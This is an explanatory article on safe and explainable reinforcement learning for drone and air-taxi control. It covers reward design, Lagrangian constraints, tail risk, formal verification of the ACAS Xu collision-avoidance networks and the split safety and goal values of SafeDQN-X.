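# Safe and Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Drones and Air Taxis

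## What the controller decides, and what "safe" and "explainable" mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers use it to train controllers for drones and for air taxis, which are small passenger aircraft meant for short trips over cities. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the aircraft observes to an action. The policy is nearly always a neural network, which is a long list of numbers. Even the deliberately small drone network trained in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 143,208 of them. An engineer cannot tell from reading these numbers whether the aircraft will clear the next obstacle or why it turned left at the last one. Safe reinforcement learning addresses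 the first problem, and explainable reinforcement learning addresses the second.

### Three jobs

"Controller" can mean different things in this field. The job that needs the fastest decisions is stabilising and steering a single drone. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that sets a four-rotor drone's total thrust and rotation rates about 33 times a second, which is close to commanding the motors. Many designs work one level higher. For example, the policy of Zhang and colleagues outputs only a desired velocity, and a conventional controller tracks it and keeps the drone stable.

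Keeping flying aircraft apart is slower work. In *tactical conflict resolution*, each aircraft changes its speed, heading or height in flight to keep its distance from the others, and decides again every second or every few seconds. Scheduling happens before take-off, when a planner limits how many flights enter a route or crossing at one time so that fewer meet there. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that combines this kind of scheduling, called demand management, with a tactical policy. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, or drone.) The cases below concern steering and separation, not scheduling.

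Any safety claim depends on the level of control at which the policy acts. A separation policy issues speed commands, so a claim that it is safe holds only if the flight controller below it carries them out. The hazards also differ between levels, since a pillar does not react to the drone flying around it, while other aircraft at a crossing are running their own policies.

### A delivery drone with three choices

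Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated package deliveries over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Twenty drones from two companies fly four fixed routes of about 10 km each, which merge at two points and cross at a third. The simulator is BlueSky, an open-source program that simulates air traffic faster than real time and is also used in several of the studies below. The drones cannot leave their routes, so they can respond to traffic only by slowing down, holding their speed or speeding up, which they decide every three seconds.

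The aircraft making the decision is the *ownship*, and any other aircraft near it is an *intruder*. The *state* is the information the decision depends on. Here it consists of the ownship's speed, heading, acceleration and distance to the next waypoint, and each intruder's speed, heading, acceleration and distance from the ownship. The drone has only an *observation* of the state, and the difference matters when its position signal is wrong. The *action* is one of the three speed changes, and the policy assigns a probability to each.

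After every action the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number, which Sharifi and colleagues build from five parts:

- Coming within 100 m of an intruder brings −1 and removes both aircraft from the simulation. Between 100 m and 500 m the penalty shrinks in a straight line from −0.1 to zero, so a drone 300 m from an intruder gets −0.05.
- Arriving at the destination brings +0.1.
- Each time step costs 0.0001, and running past the 18-minute limit costs 1.
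- Small deductions discourage speeds near the drone's limits.
- Further small deductions discourage frequent speed changes.

Training maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and three-second steps, a penalty of −1 a minute from now counts as −0.82. With γ = 0.9, it counts as −0.12, so training gives very little weight to slowing down early.

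*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard definitions of two functions that predict the return. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the aircraft follows the policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the aircraft first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In an invented example, Q shortly before a merging point is −0.03 for slowing down, −0.20 for holding speed and −0.45 for speeding up. Some algorithms learn Q and take the action with the highest value, which here is slowing down. Others adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Sharifi and colleagues use one of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if the result was better than V predicted and less likely if it was worse, and it caps each update to keep training stable. They ran 2,500 simulated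 episodes of about 12 minutes each. Each of the two companies separately trains one policy that all its drones share.

### How close is too close

*Separation* is the distance aircraft must keep from one another. Falling below it is a *loss of separation*, or *conflict*. A *near mid-air collision* (NMAC) is a pass closer than a set distance, which varies from study to study.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) uses 100 m as both the minimum horizontal separation between drones and the threshold for a near mid-air collision (NMAC). (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation.) Zongo and Wei take the figure from their own earlier work, not from a regulation. Sharifi and colleagues also set the NMAC threshold at 100 m, but they add an outer ring at 500 m, inside which a drone is no longer "well clear" of the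 other aircraft. At the cruise speed of 20 m/s in Zongo and Wei's simulation, two drones meeting head-on would cover the last 100 m between them in 2.5 seconds.

The official distance is larger for crewed aircraft. *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an NMAC as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 m) of each other, or in which a pilot or crew member reports a collision hazard. Makers of TCAS, the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, use a definition based only on distance. SKYbrary's *NMAC* (2022), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, gives their limits as 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically, both of which must be met.

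The drone threshold is therefore about two thirds of the crewed one, and it counts only horizontal distance. A drone that passes 90 m to the side of another and 50 m above it commits an NMAC under the drone threshold but not under the TCAS definition. Two drones 120 m apart at the same height commit one only under the TCAS definition. A simulation can log every pass inside the threshold, whereas under the FAA's reporting programme the flight crew decides whether an NMAC occurred and has to report it. Because of these differences, comparing a simulated NMAC rate with the rate for crewed aircraft gives little indication of which is safer.

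### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

In the delivery example, the penalty for an NMAC is ten times the reward for an arrival, but training still trades it off against the other terms. Each time step of delay carries a penalty of 0.0001, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of an NMAC weighs as much as ten time steps, or 30 seconds, of delay (ignoring the discount, the lost arrival bonus and the smaller terms). If avoiding that risk by slowing down at a merge would take more than 30 seconds, running the risk maximises reward, even if nobody at the delivery company ever decided that the time saved was worth it.

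NMACs still occur after training, even though they are penalised. Over 300 test episodes with 20 drones each, Sharifi and colleagues counted an average of 0.22 NMACs per episode when the two companies flew different types of drone and 0.30 when they flew the same type, or roughly one NMAC in every three to five episodes. A carefully built rule-based method did worse, with 0.77 and 0.53, which is a good reason to be interested in the learned policies. But these averages put no bound on what the policies will do in another episode, and still less on what they will do in traffic that the simulator never generated.

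A heavier penalty is the obvious remedy, and it has problems of its own. Tan and colleagues trained their quadrotor to fly between pillars with a fixed penalty weight at three settings:

| Penalty weight | Flights that hit a pillar | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.23% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% |
| 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% |

A collision does not end the simulated flight, so a drone can hit a pillar and still arrive. At the highest weight, the drone was fairly safe but had mostly stopped completing its task. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found a different problem with another small drone, whose training became unstable when they increased the penalties. On a humanoid robot, a well-chosen weight worked about as well as their own method, but the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw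 no clear way to pick it in advance.

### Training under a constraint

The usual next step is to take safety out of the reward and keep a separate account of it. Each time step then brings a *cost* as well as a reward, for example 1 if another aircraft is within 100 m and 0 if not. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy π and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The problem becomes

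$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where d is a limit that the engineer chooses. Many algorithms attack this through its *Lagrangian* form, which folds the constraint back into a single expression:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

If λ were fixed, this would be the old penalty again. The term λd would be a constant, and the limit would have no influence on the result, as Tan and colleagues point out. The difference is that the training keeps changing λ:

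$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

with η a small step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and cost weighs more heavily. Once the policy is below the limit, λ falls again. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation and works through an example with λ = 4. An action that beats the average by 5.2 in reward but adds 1.4 in cost scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. A duller action that gains 2.8 and adds 0.2 in cost scores 2.0, so the training favours it. Bista also warns that the price can oscillate. If it moves too slowly the policy breaks the limit, and if it moves too fast the policy becomes timid.

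The more basic weakness is that $J_C$ is an average. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with a cost limit of 25 that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the limit, even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. Similarly, if the limit is 0.01 conflicts per flight, an operator making 10,000 flights a month can have 100 conflicts a month and still comply. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can also meet its limit in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

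A tight limit does cap the probability of a violation, though. Suppose the expected number of unsafe time steps per flight is at most 0.01. Every flight with a violation has at least one such step, so the probability of a violation during a flight is at most 1%. Mestres and colleagues use this link to turn a desired probability of staying safe for a whole flight into a limit on cost. A limit of 25 unsafe steps is too loose for this, because it allows a violation on every flight.

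Tetteh and Fleming measured how bad the tail gets in practice, using simulated ground robots rather than aircraft. They ran five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on their mean cost, so the figures are not explained only by averages hiding bad episodes. On one task, however, an algorithm called constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, within the limit of 25, while its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. When the constraints were made stricter on the navigation tasks, the robots stopped making progress before the tail came within the limit. The tail did come under control, with little loss of performance, on several tasks where a simulated walking or running robot had to obey a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that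 this works where episodes that are both safe and productive are already common. By analogy, crowded airspace would be a hard case, but their experiments do not test it.

### A quadrotor trained this way

Tan and colleagues applied the Lagrangian method to their quadrotor, which had to fly around four pillars of 0.7 m radius whose positions it knew in advance. They replaced the sum of the cost over the flight with a smooth version of its maximum, because even one brief contact is a collision. To check this choice, they measured how well each score separates flights with collisions from flights without them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smooth maximum reached 0.998 and the sum 0.697.

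In 10,240 simulated flights, each with an obstacle between start and goal, the constrained policy reached the goal every time and hit a pillar in 0.44% of flights. The multiplier λ had settled at 2.29, lower than the fixed weight of 4 that had led to collisions in nearly every flight. A heavier final weight therefore cannot explain the improvement, and adjusting the weight during training evidently matters.

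The constrained policy compares less favorably with a policy trained with an older form of fixed penalty, which also reached the goal on every flight and hit nothing. The constrained policy's task cost, a measure of how smoothly and accurately the drone flies, was 31% lower, but it achieved this by passing closer to the pillars. When Tan and colleagues doubled the number of pillars and moved them closer together, the constrained policy reached the goal in 99.0% of flights, against 58.3% for the fixed-penalty policy. Each policy cut into a pillar in at least 5% of those flights.

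The safety cost also exceeded its limit, averaging 0.571 over the test flights against the 0.35 that Tan and colleagues set in training. They prove that the training approaches a policy within the limit, but the proof assumes an endless run with step sizes that shrink in a prescribed way, and they chose practical settings for the experiments instead. They also measure clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so a rotor could touch a pillar before a collision counts. On a real quadrotor, the policy flew 11 legs of a 12-leg circuit without a violation, but on the other leg the drone came up to 8 cm inside an obstacle's outline. Tan and colleagues suggest addressing such violations by enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input.

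The other two drone studies provide the same kind of evidence. In a simulated forest with 300 obstacles, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of successful flights from 66% to 87% by adding a Lagrangian constraint to PPO, but 13% of flights still failed. Mestres and colleagues constrain every update so that, with high probability, even the intermediate policies stay close to the limit. Their policy steered a Crazyflie, a very small research drone, around approaching obstacles in a real arena. They acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of the assumptions behind their theorems, including the number of simulated flights needed per update.

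Engineers who want more than good average performance have two main options. A *safety filter* runs in flight and changes the policy's input or action so that the aircraft stays in a *safe set*, such as all states in which every pair of aircraft is at least 100 m apart. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it always stays in it, and control barrier functions are one way to obtain this property. *Verification* is a mathematical proof, completed before flight, that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

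### Explanation by design and after the fact

None of these methods explains why the aircraft acted as it did. A filter can keep two drones apart even when nobody understands the policy it filters, and a policy that anyone can read may still be dangerous.

Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. In an explanation *by design* (or *intrinsic* explanation), the policy itself is readable because it is a set of rules, a decision tree, an equation or a short program. A rule for the delivery drone might be "if an intruder within 400 m will reach the merge first, slow down". A *post hoc* explanation is produced after training, for a policy that wasn't designed to be readable. Some post hoc methods, such as Shapley values and saliency maps, score how much each input contributed to an action. Others give a *counterfactual*,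 which describes a change in the situation that would have led to a different action. For example, the drone would have held its speed if the intruder had been 60 m further away. Still others train a simple model, often a decision tree, to imitate the network.

When a decision tree that imitates a neural network disagrees with it, the explanation describes the tree, but the aircraft follows the network. A policy that is readable by design avoids this mismatch because the aircraft follows the same rules that people read. However, a rule list short enough to read may not capture everything a large network can do.

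Explanations also differ in what they explain. Saulières distinguishes explanations of the whole policy, of a particular sequence of events, and of a single action, and different people need different kinds. A pilot supervising a drone or sitting in an air taxi needs a reason for one action that can be absorbed in a second or two. An air traffic controller needs the same for many aircraft at once, and also has to know what each will do next. An engineer looking for faults has more time and wants to understand the whole policy, especially where it fails.

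An investigator has to explain one sequence of decisions after the event. When the FAA investigates a near mid-air collision, its staff examine the radar, communication and weather records and, where possible, interview the cockpit crew. They cannot interview a neural network, so they need an explanation computed from the recorded observations, which is useful only if it is faithful to how the network used them. A regulator has to judge the policy as a whole before the aircraft carries anyone, and needs evidence that the explanation describes the same policy that is installed in the aircraft.

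## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

One of the most popular test cases for neural network verification is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when and which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X) family, a new generation of the TCAS equipment on today's airliners. The family also includes ACAS Xa for large crewed aircraft and ACAS sXu for small drones.

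### A table computed from a known model

The designers of ACAS X describe an encounter as a *Markov decision process*. This is a model with states, actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the states that can come next. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list seven variables that make up a state in ACAS Xu:

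- the distance between ownship and intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

ACAS Xu can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

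Each advisory has a score in each state, which is the action value Q of the previous section (without the discount, for simplicity):

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability that state s′ follows. The score of an advisory is its immediate reward plus the expected score of the best continuation. *Dynamic programming* applies this equation to every state repeatedly until the scores stop changing, producing a table of scores.

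Dynamic programming is closely related to reinforcement learning but is not a form of it. Both look for the same function Q, but dynamic programming needs P in advance, so engineers have to specify how aircraft move and with what probabilities. The program that trained the delivery drones did not have P, so it estimated returns from simulated flights.

In flight, ACAS Xu looks up the nearest grid point in the table and issues the advisory with the highest score. Because sensors are imperfect, it computes each advisory's score as a weighted average over several estimates of the true state.

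### Why the designers compressed it

Dynamic programming produces a table that takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers removed entries where neighbouring scores barely differ, which left 120 million states with five scores each. These 600 million numbers still need more than 2 GB. Modern hardware can hold that easily, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore wanted a version that fit older avionics, and they considered anything under 120 MB small enough.

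Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees. Even with 100 MB of storage, the trees chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states, and they were too large for a person to read. A neural network trained to reproduce the table's scores did better. Its training included extra penalties for errors that could change which advisory ranked first. With these penalties, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72–74% with ordinary squared error. In simulated encounters, it outperformed the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, which Julian and colleagues attributed to the network smoothing over the jumps between grid points.

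The designers later replaced the single network with 45 small ones, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reluplex*. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). It takes the other five variables as inputs and returns a score for each of the five possible advisories, and the advisory with the *lowest* score is chosen. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 13,305 weights and biases. All 45 together have about 600,000, a thousandth of the table's 600 million numbers, and take up less than 3 MB.

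An engineer can check every entry of a table, but a network also produces scores for all the inputs between the grid points. The designers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but, as Katz and colleagues point out, no number of simulations can rule out a fault in a continuous range of inputs.

### How a verifier decides a property

An engineer may want to know that a distant intruder never triggers a strong turn. Proving property 6, one of the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks, would establish this for a common situation. A verifier checks it in five steps.

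1. **Input region.** The engineer states a range for each input. In property 6 the intruder is 12,000 to 62,000 feet away (3.7 to 18.9 km), at least 40 degrees off the ownship's nose and on nearly the opposite heading. The speeds can be anything in the system's operating range.
2. **Negation.** The property requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score. The verifier searches for an input in the region for which another advisory scores as low or lower.
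3. **Equations.** Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes on max(0, z), an operation called a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit). If z is positive the neuron is active and passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on 0.
4. **Case splits.** Once it is fixed which neurons are active, the whole network is a set of linear equations, and a standard method called linear programming can tell whether they have a solution in the region. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try, so the verifier first works out the range of each z. If a range is entirely positive or entirely negative, that neuron needs no split.
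5. **Answer.** If some case has a solution, the solution is a counterexample. If no case has one, the property holds for every input in the region.

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to do by hand. Its only input is the distance x to the intruder in kilometres, and its output m is the score for turning minus the score for "clear of conflict":

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x-2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,8-x), \qquad m = 2h_1 + h_2 - 9$$

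The network outputs the advisory with the lowest score, so it advises a turn when m is negative. The property to prove is that it never advises a turn when the intruder is between 6 and 10 km away.

In this region x − 2 lies between 4 and 8. The first neuron is always active and needs no split. The range of 8 − x runs from −2 to 2, so the second neuron can be active or inactive, and h₂ lies between 0 and 2. Combining the smallest values gives m ≥ 2 × 4 + 0 − 9 = −1, which settles nothing. This bound is too pessimistic because h₁ is smallest at 6 km, while h₂ only reaches 0 at 8 km. The verifier has to split:

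- If the second neuron is active, x is between 6 and 8, and m = 2(x − 2) + (8 − x) − 9 = x − 5, which is at least 1.
- If it is inactive, x is between 8 and 10, and m = 2(x − 2) − 9 = 2x − 13, which is at least 3.

Neither case allows a turn, so the property holds at every distance in the region. If the engineer extends the region down to 4 km, the active case contains a violation. At x = 4, the network computes h₁ = 2, h₂ = 4 and m = −1. Anyone can confirm this counterexample by running the network.

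### From ten days to seconds

Katz and colleagues built the first verifier that could cope with networks of this size. It lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree temporarily, repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a neuron only after five repairs. After they had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often decided all the others. These are some of their results:

| Property | Requirement | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
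|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 8 hours |
| 6 | Distant intruder off to the side: "clear of conflict" | Proved for the one network tested | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer | – |
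| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Checking all ten properties took about ten days of computing. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that had already shown up in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the *worst* option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed for 35 of 36 networks. The team judged this acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating the previous advisory.

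Today's verifiers can check these properties in seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that includes the same networks and properties, split into 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three of the 13 tools settled every case, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 for every network in under three seconds each, whereas the 2017 verifier averaged 2.7 hours on the networks it managed to verify. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which compute bounds for many cases at once.

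The new results also resolve the question about property 7. Properties 1 to 4 account for 45 of the 47 counterexamples, and Katz and colleagues had already proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, so the remaining two counterexamples must belong to properties 7 and 8. The network can therefore command a strong turn even when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for another 100 seconds, which an engineer might have assumed it would never do.

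If a network violates a property, it matters how often. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of violating property 2, given a distribution of inputs.

These methods do not depend on how a network was trained, so they also apply to policies from reinforcement learning. The drone network of Zhang and colleagues is about eleven times the size of one ACAS Xu network, but size alone no longer prevents verification. The best tool in the 2026 contest settled all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although each case covered only small changes to a single image. It settled 63% of the cases for a set of much smaller classifiers that the organisers had picked partly for their difficulty.

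A proof is also unreliable if the program that produced it can make errors. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that this leaves no strict guarantee. In 2026, the organisers rejected at least one ACAS Xu answer from each of three of the 13 tools. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, so some verifiers now record the steps of their proofs for a separate program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) develops ways to shorten these proofs and tests them on several networks, including ACAS Xu.

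Two other designs from 2026 go back to using the lookup table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a verifier compares the network's possible advisories with the table's, box by box. In flight, the system uses the stored table entry if the current state falls in one of the stored boxes, and the network everywhere else. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses no network and stores the table as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. An engineer can check a property by intersecting the diagram with the set of forbidden cases. This also works for properties that compare two inputs, such as "an intruder approaching from behind at a lower speed gets 'clear of conflict'". Network verifiers usually take a separate range for each input, which cannot express such a comparison.

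### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a single network. During an encounter, however, the system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory affects how the aircraft moves and which of the 45 networks is used next. Satisfying a property at every step therefore does not guarantee that the sequence of advisories is safe. For example, Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder approaches head-on at close range, but a network that alternated between left and right turns would satisfy it while the aircraft flew almost straight at the intruder.

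Closed-loop verification covers the network and the aircraft's motion together. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves closed-loop safety for two simplified, openly available systems modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu. It does this by computing reachable sets, which contain all the states the aircraft could get to.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the 45 networks themselves. To make the problem as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) here means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet (152 m) apart horizontally and have no vertical separation.

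Their method works backwards from all possible NMACs, which they divided into about 1.27 million cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each cell, the program computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the network on those states to check whether it would have issued the advisory that leads to the cell. It keeps the states where the network would have done so and goes back another second. If no states are left, the cell is safe. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to an NMAC. The program rounds each state to a grid before running the network, to keep the number of runs finite.

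The search found collisions within a minute, and they still happened when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. In another, the ownship is already moving clear of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turn it back into the intruder's path. A third was probably caused by the input format, in which the direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees as it passes directly behind the ownship. At that moment, a few seconds before the NMAC, the advisory switches from a weak left to a strong right.

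The turn back into danger is the most worrying of these, because without the system there would have been no collision. Designers usually judge collision avoidance by how much it reduces total NMACs, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing some NMACs itself. Random simulation also rarely finds such cases. When Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft closing vertically, the average batch contained 0.07 NMACs, so most batches contained none.

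Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (305 to 366 m/s), after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. These speeds are around the speed of sound, so the proof has little practical value for drones. It also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. An engineer could install the rounding step in the aircraft so that the proof covers the system that flies, which they suggest might appeal to certifiers.

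Relaxing the assumptions makes a guarantee harder to get. If the intruder is faster and manoeuvres to cause a collision, no advisory can prevent it. Bak and Tran describe an earlier proof for the simplified version of ACAS Xu that can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. However, it fixed both aircraft at a single speed and still took 227 hours of processor time.

### What the advisory plots explain

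Researchers often show the behaviour of ACAS Xu as a map seen from above. The ownship is at the centre, and the colour of each point shows the advisory the system would issue if the intruder were there. Everything else, including both speeds and the intruder's heading, stays fixed.

The map works as a counterfactual explanation of a single decision. A pilot can see that the system advises a strong left now and how much further away the intruder would have to be for the advisory to change. An engineer can compare the table's map with the network's to see where compression moved a boundary, or look for isolated specks of the wrong colour inside a uniform area. Unlike an imitation of the policy, the map is faithful at every sampled point because its colours come from the policy itself.

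But each map varies only two of the seven variables, so a fault may lie on a map that nobody has drawn. A wrong advisory can also fall between the sampled points, which is one reason Katz and colleagues give for verifying the networks. The two methods complement each other, since an engineer can find an area on the map that should be uniform and use a verifier to prove that it is. Neither method explains *why* a boundary lies where it does. The table's boundaries result from the probabilities and rewards that the designers wrote down, but the network was only trained to copy the resulting scores.

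### The version for small drones

ACAS Xu has an official standard, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020). RTCA is a US organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment. The counterexamples above concern an early prototype and do not show that equipment built to this standard is unsafe.

The prototype's networks cover ownship speeds from 100 feet per second (30 m/s) upwards, which excludes a delivery drone cruising at 20 m/s. Small drones have their own version, ACAS sXu. According to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the FAA, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. It is designed to avoid crewed aircraft and other drones, and to account for obstacles and terrain.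 Unmanned Systems Technology's *uas airborne collision avoidance system successfully tested* (2018) reports the first test flights, at Griffiss Airport in New York State.

ACAS sXu has since entered the standards for *detect and avoid*, the equipment that lets a drone keep clear of other aircraft when the drone is out of its pilot's sight. ASTM International, another standards body, announced that RTCA's committee on collision avoidance would write the performance standard for ACAS sXu. In the February 2023 edition of its own detect-and-avoid standard, F3442, ASTM International (2023) names ACAS sXu as a reference architecture, an example of a design the standard is meant to cover. This does not approve any product for flight. According to ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, F3442 is meant for lower-risk airspace, typically below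 about 1,200 feet (366 m), on the assumption that the drone will seldom meet a crewed aircraft.

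## SafeDQN-X: separate values for safety and for reaching the goal

In the invented example of the delivery drone, holding speed before the merge had a value of −0.20. That number combines the danger of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the penalty for arriving late, so a person supervising the drone could not tell from it whether the drone was about to come too close to another aircraft or only to arrive a minute late.

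In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained one network to estimate an action's value for safety and another to estimate its value for reaching the goal. Their system, SafeDQN-X, uses the two values to choose safer actions and displays them as an explanation. They describe their work as the first to study both explainability and vulnerability to attack in learned air traffic control. Hermans (2021) had already split the values for aircraft conflicts 18 months earlier, in the master's thesis *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Wang and colleagues added a rule that excludes actions with a poor safety value, and they tested how an attacker could exploit the split.

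### One aircraft among fixed routes

In *free flight*, each aircraft chooses its own path instead of following a controller's instructions. Wang and colleagues simulated one free-flying aircraft on a flat map with 3 to 25 fixed routes. One other aircraft flies along each route at a constant heading and speed, and never reacts to the free-flying aircraft. The free-flying aircraft enters at a corner and has 1,000 time steps to reach a random target.

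The policy receives 20 numbers. Twelve are the positions and velocities of the three nearest intruders. The other eight are the ownship's position, velocity, speed and heading, and the position of the target. Including only three intruders keeps the input the same size in any traffic. But the three nearest aircraft are not always the most urgent, since a faster one farther away may arrive first. At each step the policy picks one of nine actions, each of which combines speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with turning left, turning right or holding the heading.

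The reward is +1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision (meaning an NMAC), −0.5 for a conflict and −0.0001 for any other step. The paper doesn't give the distance that defines an NMAC or a conflict, so readers can compare its rates across its own models but not with those in the delivery-drone study.

### Two values that add up

A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is a neural network that takes the observation and returns an estimate of Q for every action. A plain DQN learns from the whole reward. Wang and colleagues divide the reward into a goal part, which contains the +1 and the step cost, and a safety part, which contains the penalties for collisions and conflicts:

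$$r_t = r_t^{\text{goal}} + r_t^{\text{safety}}$$

The return is a sum of rewards, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Q therefore splits in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^{\text{goal}}\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t^{\text{safety}}\Bigr] = Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{safety}}(s,a)$$

One DQN learns each part.

The equation holds only if both values are based on the same future behaviour, which is easy to get wrong in training. Training a DQN moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action expected to follow. If each network is trained with the a′ that scores best by its own measure, the safety value describes an aircraft that evades from now on, while the goal value describes one that heads straight for the target. Their sum can then overestimate what the aircraft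 can achieve, because it can't always do both at once.

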